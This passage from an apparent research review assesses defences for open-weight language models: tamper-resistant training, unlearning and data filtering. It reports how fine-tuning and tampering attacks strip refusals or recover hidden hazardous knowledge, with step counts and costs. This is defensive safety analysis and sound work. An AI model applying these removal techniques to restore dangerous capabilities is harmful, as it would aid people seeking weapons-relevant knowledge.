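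All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The best defense, TAR, lowered Llama 3 8B's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Most buyers would probably choose a different model because of this loss.

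The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAR, since TamperBench measures refusals and TAR's own results were much better for hazardous knowledge. The harmfulness score also doesn't show that an answer is correct.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 percent and still left them with an average harmfulness of at least 0.70 after malicious attacks. Most of the others, including SDD, made almost no difference on two of the three models. SDD, like SEAM, is meant to make a model degrade under harmful fine-tuning, but TamperBench has not tested SEAM. Some defences that resist fine-tuning fail against other kinds of tampering, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports for a small model with a self-destructive safeguard.

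In preliminary tests on larger models, the researchers used only 64 harmful examples. A model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. Larger models therefore seem at least as easy to alter for anyone who has the hardware.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When an attacker could take at most 64 steps and only 2 percent of the examples were harmful, a defence called Booster lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, after the researchers tuned its settings. A version of TAR lowered another model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, the same defences left scores of 0.82 or more.

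### Why inventors and outsiders get different results

Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and colleagues, write that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in tests by other researchers is only several hundred.

This can happen even when researchers are careful. They test a new defence against a list of attacks, fix the weaknesses they find, and test it again. Tamirisa and colleagues openly reported doing this. One kind of attack broke an early version of TAR and brought the biology score back to 58.7 percent. After they added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, the same attack reached only 29.7 percent. But because they had adjusted the defence in response to the tests, the final list of attacks was no longer a fair sample of what a stranger might try.

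Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which attacks a defence is supposed to withstand, and compare this to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. There is no agreed equivalent for models yet, though TamperBench's search is a reasonable start.

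### Longer rehearsals

If TAR fails because its simulated attacks are too short or too few, longer ones might help. But TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update to the starting weights, so the compute it needs rises quickly as the attacks get longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, presents PATCHER, a method that needs less compute.

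PATCHER simulates an attack of 300 steps and records how far it moved each weight. This record, δ, is the attack vector. The software then makes 1,000 updates to the starting weights θ, using the same δ each time, to reduce the following sum:

½ × error(θ + δ) + ½ × error(θ)

Both errors measure how poorly the model produces safe answers to harmful requests, the first after the recorded attack and the second for the model as it stands. After every 1,000 updates, the software simulates a new 300-step attack on the improved weights. Its 15 cycles take 4,500 steps of simulated attack, while a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would have taken 4.5 million.

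The saving makes the updates somewhat less accurate, because δ goes out of date as the weights change. The researchers proved that this adds only a small error to each update when the training steps are small. A larger error comes from rehearsing attacks that are shorter than the real one. Their proof covers how well the defender can calculate its updates, not how much an attacker would have to spend.

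PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, slightly less than TAR took. The researchers tested it mainly on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The standard attack ran for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. The table gives the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench collection that succeeded after the attack.

| Test | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
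|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples of the kind used in rehearsals | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Harmful examples from a second source | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Harmful examples from a third source | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| First test repeated on Llama 3 8B | 90.7% | 56.4% |
| First test with the attacker's most effective training settings | 90.0% | 72.0% |

PATCHER gave a large improvement in the first test and also made the model more resistant to cleverly worded requests. But its advantage shrank when the attack differed from the rehearsals, and almost disappeared with the third source. In two of four tests where the attacker trained the model towards a different goal, ordinary safety training did slightly better than PATCHER on average. The researchers acknowledge that PATCHER is still vulnerable to some settings and suggest rehearsing a wider range of them.

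The PATCHER paper reports its main tests over five runs with different random choices, which answers one of Qi and colleagues' criticisms of earlier work. But no outside group has published a test of PATCHER, and only one in five examples in its standard attack is harmful, while TamperBench's full-strength attacks use only harmful examples. Comparing attacks by number of steps is also misleading, because PATCHER's 2,000-step attack handles four examples at a time, or 8,000 in total, while TAR's typical 500-step attack handles 64 at a time, or 32,000.

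The PATCHER experiments are also an independent but inconclusive test of older defences. TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training in the first test, with 91.2 percent of requests succeeding. But the researchers had changed TAR's settings to match the other methods, and used far smaller batches than its inventors had.

PATCHER improved quickly as the researchers extended the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps, but only slightly after that. They think the gains shrink because a long simulated attack using one set of examples leaves the model in a different state from a real attack using another set.

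### Is a higher cost enough?

Tamirisa and colleagues, who support tamper resistance, write that an attacker can eventually get around it, but that it "raises the initial costs for adversaries". They consider it a supplement to other protections. They also argue that it may help developers legally, since US law generally expects companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may make tampering harder in some cases, even though they offer no protection against the worst case.

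A safe that holds out for 15 minutes is useful because a guard or the police may arrive in that time, but nobody will interrupt a person working on a private copy of a model. Only one person has to pay to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can then download the result. Even if a defence raised the cost of removing a model's refusals from $200 to $20,000, that would be only about $1.30 per download at the average number of downloads found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*.

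The argument for these defences is stronger when users don't intend to remove a model's safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents won't search through 40 combinations of settings to find the most harmful one. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning left an undefended Llama 3 8B with an average harmfulness of 0.35, and a defence that builds on circuit breaking lowered this to 0.26. The defence did not change the average for malicious attacks. A developer might reasonably use it anyway, because the defended model scored about the same on MMLU-Pro as the undefended one.

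Making safeguards harder to remove could also matter for the largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few organisations can fine-tune. A defence that discourages most of those organisations might delay the first modified copy by months. There is no good evidence on this yet. The TAR paper used models with 8 billion weights and warns that larger models would require more efficient methods, and the largest model in TamperBench has a fortieth as many weights as K3.1 Pro.

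## Does unlearning delete knowledge or hide it?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, and tamper-resistant training has only made that knowledge somewhat harder for a buyer to reach. Unlearning aims to delete the knowledge from the finished model, so that removing the refusals would not expose it. Ideally, it would produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted material, at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining.

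### RMU and the WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a leading method for unlearning dangerous knowledge and the test researchers commonly use to judge such methods.

The test is called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Experts wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, lies close to it or forms one component of it. Tamirisa and colleagues used these questions to test TAR. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

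The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Like circuit breaking, it works on a model's representations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. RMU fine-tunes the model to make this sum as small as possible:

‖h − c × u‖² (on hazardous text) + α × ‖h − h₀‖² (on ordinary text)

Here h is the list that one chosen layer produces, and h₀ is the original model's list for the same text. The bars stand for the distance between two lists. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far the method pushes in that direction, and α sets how much the ordinary text matters.

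The first part of the sum pushes the representation of any hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless list, which the later layers can't use. The second part keeps the representation of all other text as it was. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so it takes little compute even for fairly large models.

Li and colleagues tried RMU on Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, and on the computer security questions from 44.0 to 28.2 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. The damage was less precise than these averages suggest, because the model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

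Some early evidence suggested that RMU had removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal layers, and these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer got one from an unmodified model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500. They ran this search on only two questions, though, and because RMU changes only three layers, they wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They recommended it mainly for models that stay on the developer's server, and acknowledged that it does not stop people from retraining an open-weight model.

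### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

If a buyer fine-tunes an unlearned model on biology papers and its WMDP score goes back up, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have relearned it from the papers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can distinguish these two cases.

They started from a strict definition of deletion. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has deleted that fact, the weights should look no different from the way they would have looked if the true date had been 1949. In symbols:

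I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, no method can recover the answer from the weights.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The model can't work out the 157 from the 628, so if it recovers them, they must still have been in the weights.

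They did this with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, raises the model's error on the unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. Besides the dates, they used general-knowledge questions from unrelated subjects and a set of WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping ones. They measured the result like this:

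recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

When unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method. The methods had evidently hidden most of the knowledge rather than deleted it.

The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that had forgotten everything would still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 65 percent, complete deletion would give a recovery rate of 38 percent. A rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 57 percent, so about four fifths of the score above guessing would have returned, which is still far too much for a method that is supposed to delete knowledge.

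Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25 percent, and fine-tuning still restored most of the event dates.

They found one exception. When they taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then had it unlearn them, gradient difference and training on wrong answers held the recovery rate below 35 percent, not much better than guessing. RMU's rate was still high. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be shallower than knowledge from pretraining and therefore easier to remove. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts like these, which probably makes the methods look better at removing pretrained knowledge than they are.

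A high recovery rate is strong evidence of hiding, but a low one is weaker evidence of deletion. To check the test, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays were still present. They taught it the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98 to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83 percent, recovering most of the hidden knowledge but not all of it. They also warn that the test could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because undoing the hiding for some facts would not undo it for the rest.

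### Attacks on unlearned models up to early 2025

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, it may be no safer than refusal training. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They took Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr and made two more versions. One used NPO, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. The other had ordinary refusal training on the same hazardous topics. The original Zephyr scored 64.4 percent on the biology questions.

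| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Best attack that changed no weights | 64.7% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

The ten examples came from a collection of texts that the unlearning was supposed to leave alone, so they can't have taught the model the hazardous material. RMU did worse than refusal training against both kinds of attack. NPO did better, and the researchers saw signs that it removed knowledge more deeply, but it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 6 points.

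Łucki and colleagues also adapted the automated search that had failed for Li and colleagues, and found prompts that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 percent. Attackers usually adapt to a defence once they know how it works, so the standard attacks alone are not a very hard test.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran broader tests with less tailored attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They then ran eleven attacks on every model. Five searched for prompts, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity.

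The circuit-breaking method best balanced removing hazardous knowledge with keeping the model useful. It cut the biology score from 70 to 26 percent. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66. Tampering also raised RMU's score from 26 to 57 percent and that of ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) from 24 to 71, fully reversing ELM's unlearning. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could easily reverse leading methods within 16 steps.

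Only TAR resisted, at 36 percent, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a dialogue test, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

Some of these fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, including hazardous ones, so they could have taught the model something new. But 16 steps is very little training, and given Deeb and Roger's results, the attacks more likely recovered hidden knowledge. Several of these unlearning methods looked quite effective against users who can only send text, but not against a buyer with the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues had found the same gap for circuit breaking.

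### How many steps it took in 2026

In a newer paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the same way. They fine-tuned each version until it scored more than 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions or had taken 510 steps, and repeated this at several learning rates, or step sizes. The table shows the average number of steps at the lowest rate, a middle rate and the highest rate.

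| Version | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | over 510 | 40 | 46 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | over 510 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO with a flatter loss surface | over 510 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Gradient difference | over 510 | 70 | 50 |
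| No unlearning | 93 | 20 | 10 |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine versions were still below 60 percent when the training ended. But attackers can choose the rate, and at the middle rate every version passed 60 percent within 70 steps.

The bottom row is the baseline for the others. The model with no unlearning started at only 48.2 percent and needed 20 steps to reach the target. Che and colleagues had measured 70 percent on a close relative of this model, so part of the gain from training probably came from the model getting used to the test's format. Compared with this baseline, at the middle rate, RMU added about 10 steps to the attack, ELM added about three, and even TAR and gradient difference added only about 50. The researchers seem to have checked the score every ten steps, so a difference of three is hardly measurable.

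Rosati and colleagues were proposing a new method, so they had a reason to show that existing ones fail. But RepNoise is an earlier invention of Rosati's own, and it does no better in the table than the rest. The test's main weakness, which Deeb and Roger had pointed out in tests of this type, is that it is hard to say how many training steps learning from scratch would take without a model that never had the knowledge. Models trained on filtered data can supply that comparison.

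Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, mainly on methods that retrain the weights. They distinguish between a model that stops expressing some knowledge, one whose internal traces of it have weakened, and one equivalent to a model trained without it. They consider the last necessary for hazardous knowledge, and found that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

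### Flatter loss surfaces

One proposed remedy is based on the idea that a small change to an unlearned model's weights can bring the knowledge back. If the model's error is pictured as a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights, the unlearned model may sit in a narrow pit, which a small push in almost any direction would take it out of. Fan and colleagues (2025) therefore used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for a broad, flat valley instead. At each step, SAM finds the small change to the weights that would do most harm to the unlearning, then trains the model to withstand it.

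Two other groups have since tested this, and neither found much benefit. In the table above, adding SAM to NPO raised the number of steps from 40 to 43 at the middle rate and from 46 to 63 at the highest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that SAM's gains were inconsistent and often reduced the model's general ability. Rosati and colleagues suggest that this is to be expected because an attacker can take larger steps on a flat surface without losing control of the training, which may make the attack faster.

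### Changing the less obvious parts of a representation

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause of the problem in the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Across many hazardous texts, these numbers vary a lot along a few directions, which the researchers call dominant components, and only slightly along the others, which they call minor components. The dominant components reflect what the texts have in common, and the minor ones carry details of particular texts.

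They found that ordinary unlearning changes mostly the dominant components, and that retraining restores these first. Using a simplified model of training, they derived how much of the change along a given direction an attacker would reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is how much the representations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. An attack long enough to reverse 95 percent of the change along a dominant direction would reverse about 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variation. This also explains why Deeb and Roger could recover some facts by training on others. Both sets of facts shared the dominant directions, so reversing the change along those directions for one set also reversed it for the other.

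Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components before calculating what to change, so the unlearning mainly affects the minor ones. MCU can be added to other methods, and Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, much as circuit breaking does. They also combined it with CIR, a 2025 technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant directions from each weight update. They tested the results on Deeb and Roger's held-out facts, and the table gives the scores before and after the attack.

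| Method | Biology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% → 48.7% | 28.8% → 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

The last row is much better than anything in the earlier studies. After the attack the biology score was barely above chance, and the model's general knowledge was almost unchanged, at 64.5 percent on MMLU compared with 65.1 before unlearning. But most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR improved the result by a few more points, and adding it to RMU alone made very little difference.

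These results need outside confirmation. The inventors ran all the tests, on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights, and the history of TAR shows how much a defence's record can change when other people attack it. Deeb and Roger also said their test might miss knowledge that a method had hidden separately for each fact, and MCU moves the unlearning into directions that differ from one text to another. The low scores are therefore consistent with either deletion or this kind of hiding.

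### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material. Judged only by behaviour, this is about as good as unlearning could be, but a little fine-tuning brought the old ability back.

The researchers then used distillation, which means they trained a new network, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned model. The new network learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't acquire most of the knowledge hidden in the old weights. Distillation is therefore a more convincing way to delete knowledge than any adjustment of the old weights.

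Its drawback is the computing needed to train a new network from scratch, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. Lee and colleagues offer a compromise in which the developer partly scrambles the old weights with random noise and then retrains them on the unlearned model's outputs. More noise makes the result more robust but requires more retraining. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent as much computing.

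They obtained these figures on small models and artificial tasks, such as removing one type of arithmetic. They also reported better resistance on WMDP, but again they were testing their own method. A saving of 20 to 40 percent is worthwhile, but for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the remaining cost would still be close to that of a second pretraining run. Distillation probably makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one for release and could apply unlearning to the large model first.

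### What a WMDP score leaves out

Almost all of this evidence rests on multiple-choice scores, which are only a proxy for dangerous ability. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps for making one. In support of the proxy, they found that RMU also lowered scores on a private set of more hazardous biology questions. This result links the public questions to more sensitive knowledge, but it doesn't show what anyone could do with that knowledge.

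Test scores can also overstate what a model can do, because researchers usually check which of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability instead of asking it to write an answer. A model can therefore do well on the test without being able to produce a sentence. When Łucki and colleagues tested RMU, some of their prompts restored most of the biology score while the model still produced gibberish. Others made it write normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. A recovered score of 60 percent is therefore an upper estimate of how useful the model has become to an attacker.

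Low scores can mislead too. In the tests by Che and colleagues, gradient difference brought the biology score down to 25 percent, the same as guessing, but the model could no longer do much of anything and scored 1.3 out of 10 for conversation. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a newer set of unlearning tests for AI agents, methods that change a model's weights generally rest on the assumption that its answers to questions are enough to reveal what knowledge is left. Deeb and Roger's results are a good reason to reject that assumption.

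The test's limits don't support the claim that unlearning deletes knowledge. The studies compare answers to the same questions before and after an attack. If hidden answers return after ten harmless examples, they were still in the weights, whether or not they would help anyone build a weapon. The limits matter more for judging the danger. A model with 8 billion weights that has regained its WMDP score may still be of little use to an attacker, but the same recovery in a much more capable model could be serious.

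Researchers know even less about whether unlearning deletes skills or hides them. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, and they say that an ability such as programming is hard to divide up in that way. Training on some programming tasks will always help with others, so the return of the skill would not prove that the model had kept it. A developer who tried to remove a model's hacking skills, rather than its knowledge of facts about hacking, would have no comparable way to check whether the attempt had worked.

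## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of training last longer?

Unlearning leaves most of the unwanted knowledge in the weights, where a buyer can recover it. Filtering the training data keeps that knowledge out from the start, so a buyer has to teach it to the model. In published comparisons, this takes from 1.5 to more than ten times as much fine-tuning as reversing unlearning or circuit breaking. Anyone who has the missing material can still do it with little compute.

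### How Deep Ignorance filtered its text

Language models train on hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a two-stage filter, with a fast check for every document and a slower one for those that look suspicious.

In the first stage, a simple program searches each document for blocklisted terms such as "pathogen". A large language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 91 percent of the total, go straight into the training data.

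The rest go to ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from harmless text. Because ModernBERT processes so few documents, it used 0.83 percent as much computing as training the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model read 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material.

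| Filter | Documents removed, first 500 billion tokens | Documents removed, last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% |

The strong filter skipped ModernBERT and dropped every document that the blocklist flagged. The weak filter used ModernBERT only on the last 50 billion tokens. Most of the filtering therefore relied on keywords alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter has a precision of 44 percent when it catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it removes is harmless.

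O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text they had filtered out by repeating some of the remaining text. The filtered models then did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. None of the models was very capable, though. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored above 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions, and did not turn them into chatbots.

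### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The WMDP questions are easier to guess than they look, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were hidden, but filtering lowered the score less than circuit breaking did when the options were visible.

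To test how long the effect of filtering would last, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the blocklist. Two passes came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. By their estimate, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

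Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps as the most an attacker needs to recover the lost performance. They price a run of that length, about ten hours on a single H200, at only $50. It uses 305 million tokens, 0.06 percent of the number used in the model's original training.

O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much computing. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand, and that AI agents are making the engineering easier.

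The researchers expect an attacker's main obstacle to be the data. Even the fairly harmless WMDP questions and documents were expensive to produce. Assembling a comparable collection might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be, and the researchers leave that question open.

They also tried to make relearning harder by teaching the model falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with wrong facts, then mixed the results into the last part of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them familiar enough with biology vocabulary to guess better.

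### When the user supplies the information

A filtered model can still use information that appears in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly when given only the questions, but did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped them from using the abstracts. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

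The researchers argue that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is true in their test, where one abstract answers each question, but it may not be true of a much more capable model that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

The same weakness can be useful when a model runs on the developer's own server. The developer could give trusted scientists a model connected to a database of sensitive papers and give everyone else the same model without it.

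### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep or discard an entire farming article that contains two sentences about disease. If it keeps the article, the model may learn from those two sentences, because models learn from short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. They tried two versions:

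- Loss masking leaves the unwanted tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

The researchers needed a classifier that could judge each token in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. To get labelled examples, they looked at which internal features of Google's Gemma 2 model responded to each token and picked out those related to medicine. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels and used it to filter the full text.

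The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any truly dangerous ability, so medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge. The largest could learn enough medicine for its absence to be measurable. The aim was to remove knowledge of medicine but keep knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

The filter worked very well by this standard. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Their written answers were sometimes fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Biology was the only other subject in which scores fell, and they fell only slightly.

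### What a slowdown of 7,000 times means

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error on medical text

For the largest models, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. After its full training, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown grew with model size because larger models learn more medicine when their training data is unfiltered.

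Slowdown measures how far behind the filtered model is, but not how much training it would need to catch up. The unfiltered model in the comparison starts from random weights, and medical text appears only occasionally in its training data. But a buyer starts with a model that already handles English and biology, and can train it only on medicine.

In a separate test of recovery, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the number of tokens this took with the number needed to reverse RMU, the unlearning method.

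| Method, at 1.8 billion weights | Slowdown | Fine-tuning tokens needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering, loss masking | not stated | 3 times |
| Token filtering, removal | over 7,000 | 13 times |

Removing tokens produced a slowdown more than 200 times as large as removing documents, but made recovery only about nine times as long. RMU shows even more clearly that the size of the loss doesn't determine how much fine-tuning recovery takes. The RMU model began with a much higher error on medical text than the filtered models, but its error dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning started because it had less to learn.

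The slowdown also depends on an accurate classifier. The best classifier disagreed with the labels on 11 percent of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added more errors. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but this harms the model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses.

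### Protein models and the $80 repair

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested more directly how much effort it takes to restore missing knowledge. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as other models learn from text. Biologists use these models to make predictions, such as how a mutation will affect a protein, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights.

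The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the ESM-2 design. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on data that excluded either all viral proteins or a narrower group. The widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the data.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. One test measured the correlation between the predicted effects of mutations and laboratory results, with 1 meaning that the model ranked the mutations perfectly. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were left out of training. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

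The damage was uneven, however. In the largest model, most of it affected predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. An average over all viruses can therefore hide a dangerous group that the filter barely affects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld proteins until they predicted viral sequences as well as unfiltered models of the same size. Costs in the table use the paper's rate of $4 per H100 hour for every model size. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations.

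| Weights | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The recovery seems to have been real. When the researchers gave the restored and unfiltered models the same further training on laboratory measurements, the two predicted viral mutations almost equally well. However, restoring the viral ability made the models slightly worse at other proteins.

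Even fine-tuning on harmless data restored some of the lost ability. After training only on measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model had closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. On a separate set of tests, it closed 33 percent. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

The study has several limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. They suspect that longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. Their cost figures leave out the work of finding and preparing the viral proteins, though most of these are public. They also tried only one kind of attack, and a cheaper one may exist.

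### Why a large loss can be cheap to repair

A filter is effective if the released model lacks the unwanted ability, and durable if restoring that ability takes a lot of further training. The protein models show how a filter can be effective without being durable. Viral proteins are a small part of the data, and a model trained on all the others has already learned most of what proteins have in common, so the buyer only has to train it on what is missing. Models of every size in Maiwald and colleagues recovered within 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than half a percent of the 315 billion in their original training.

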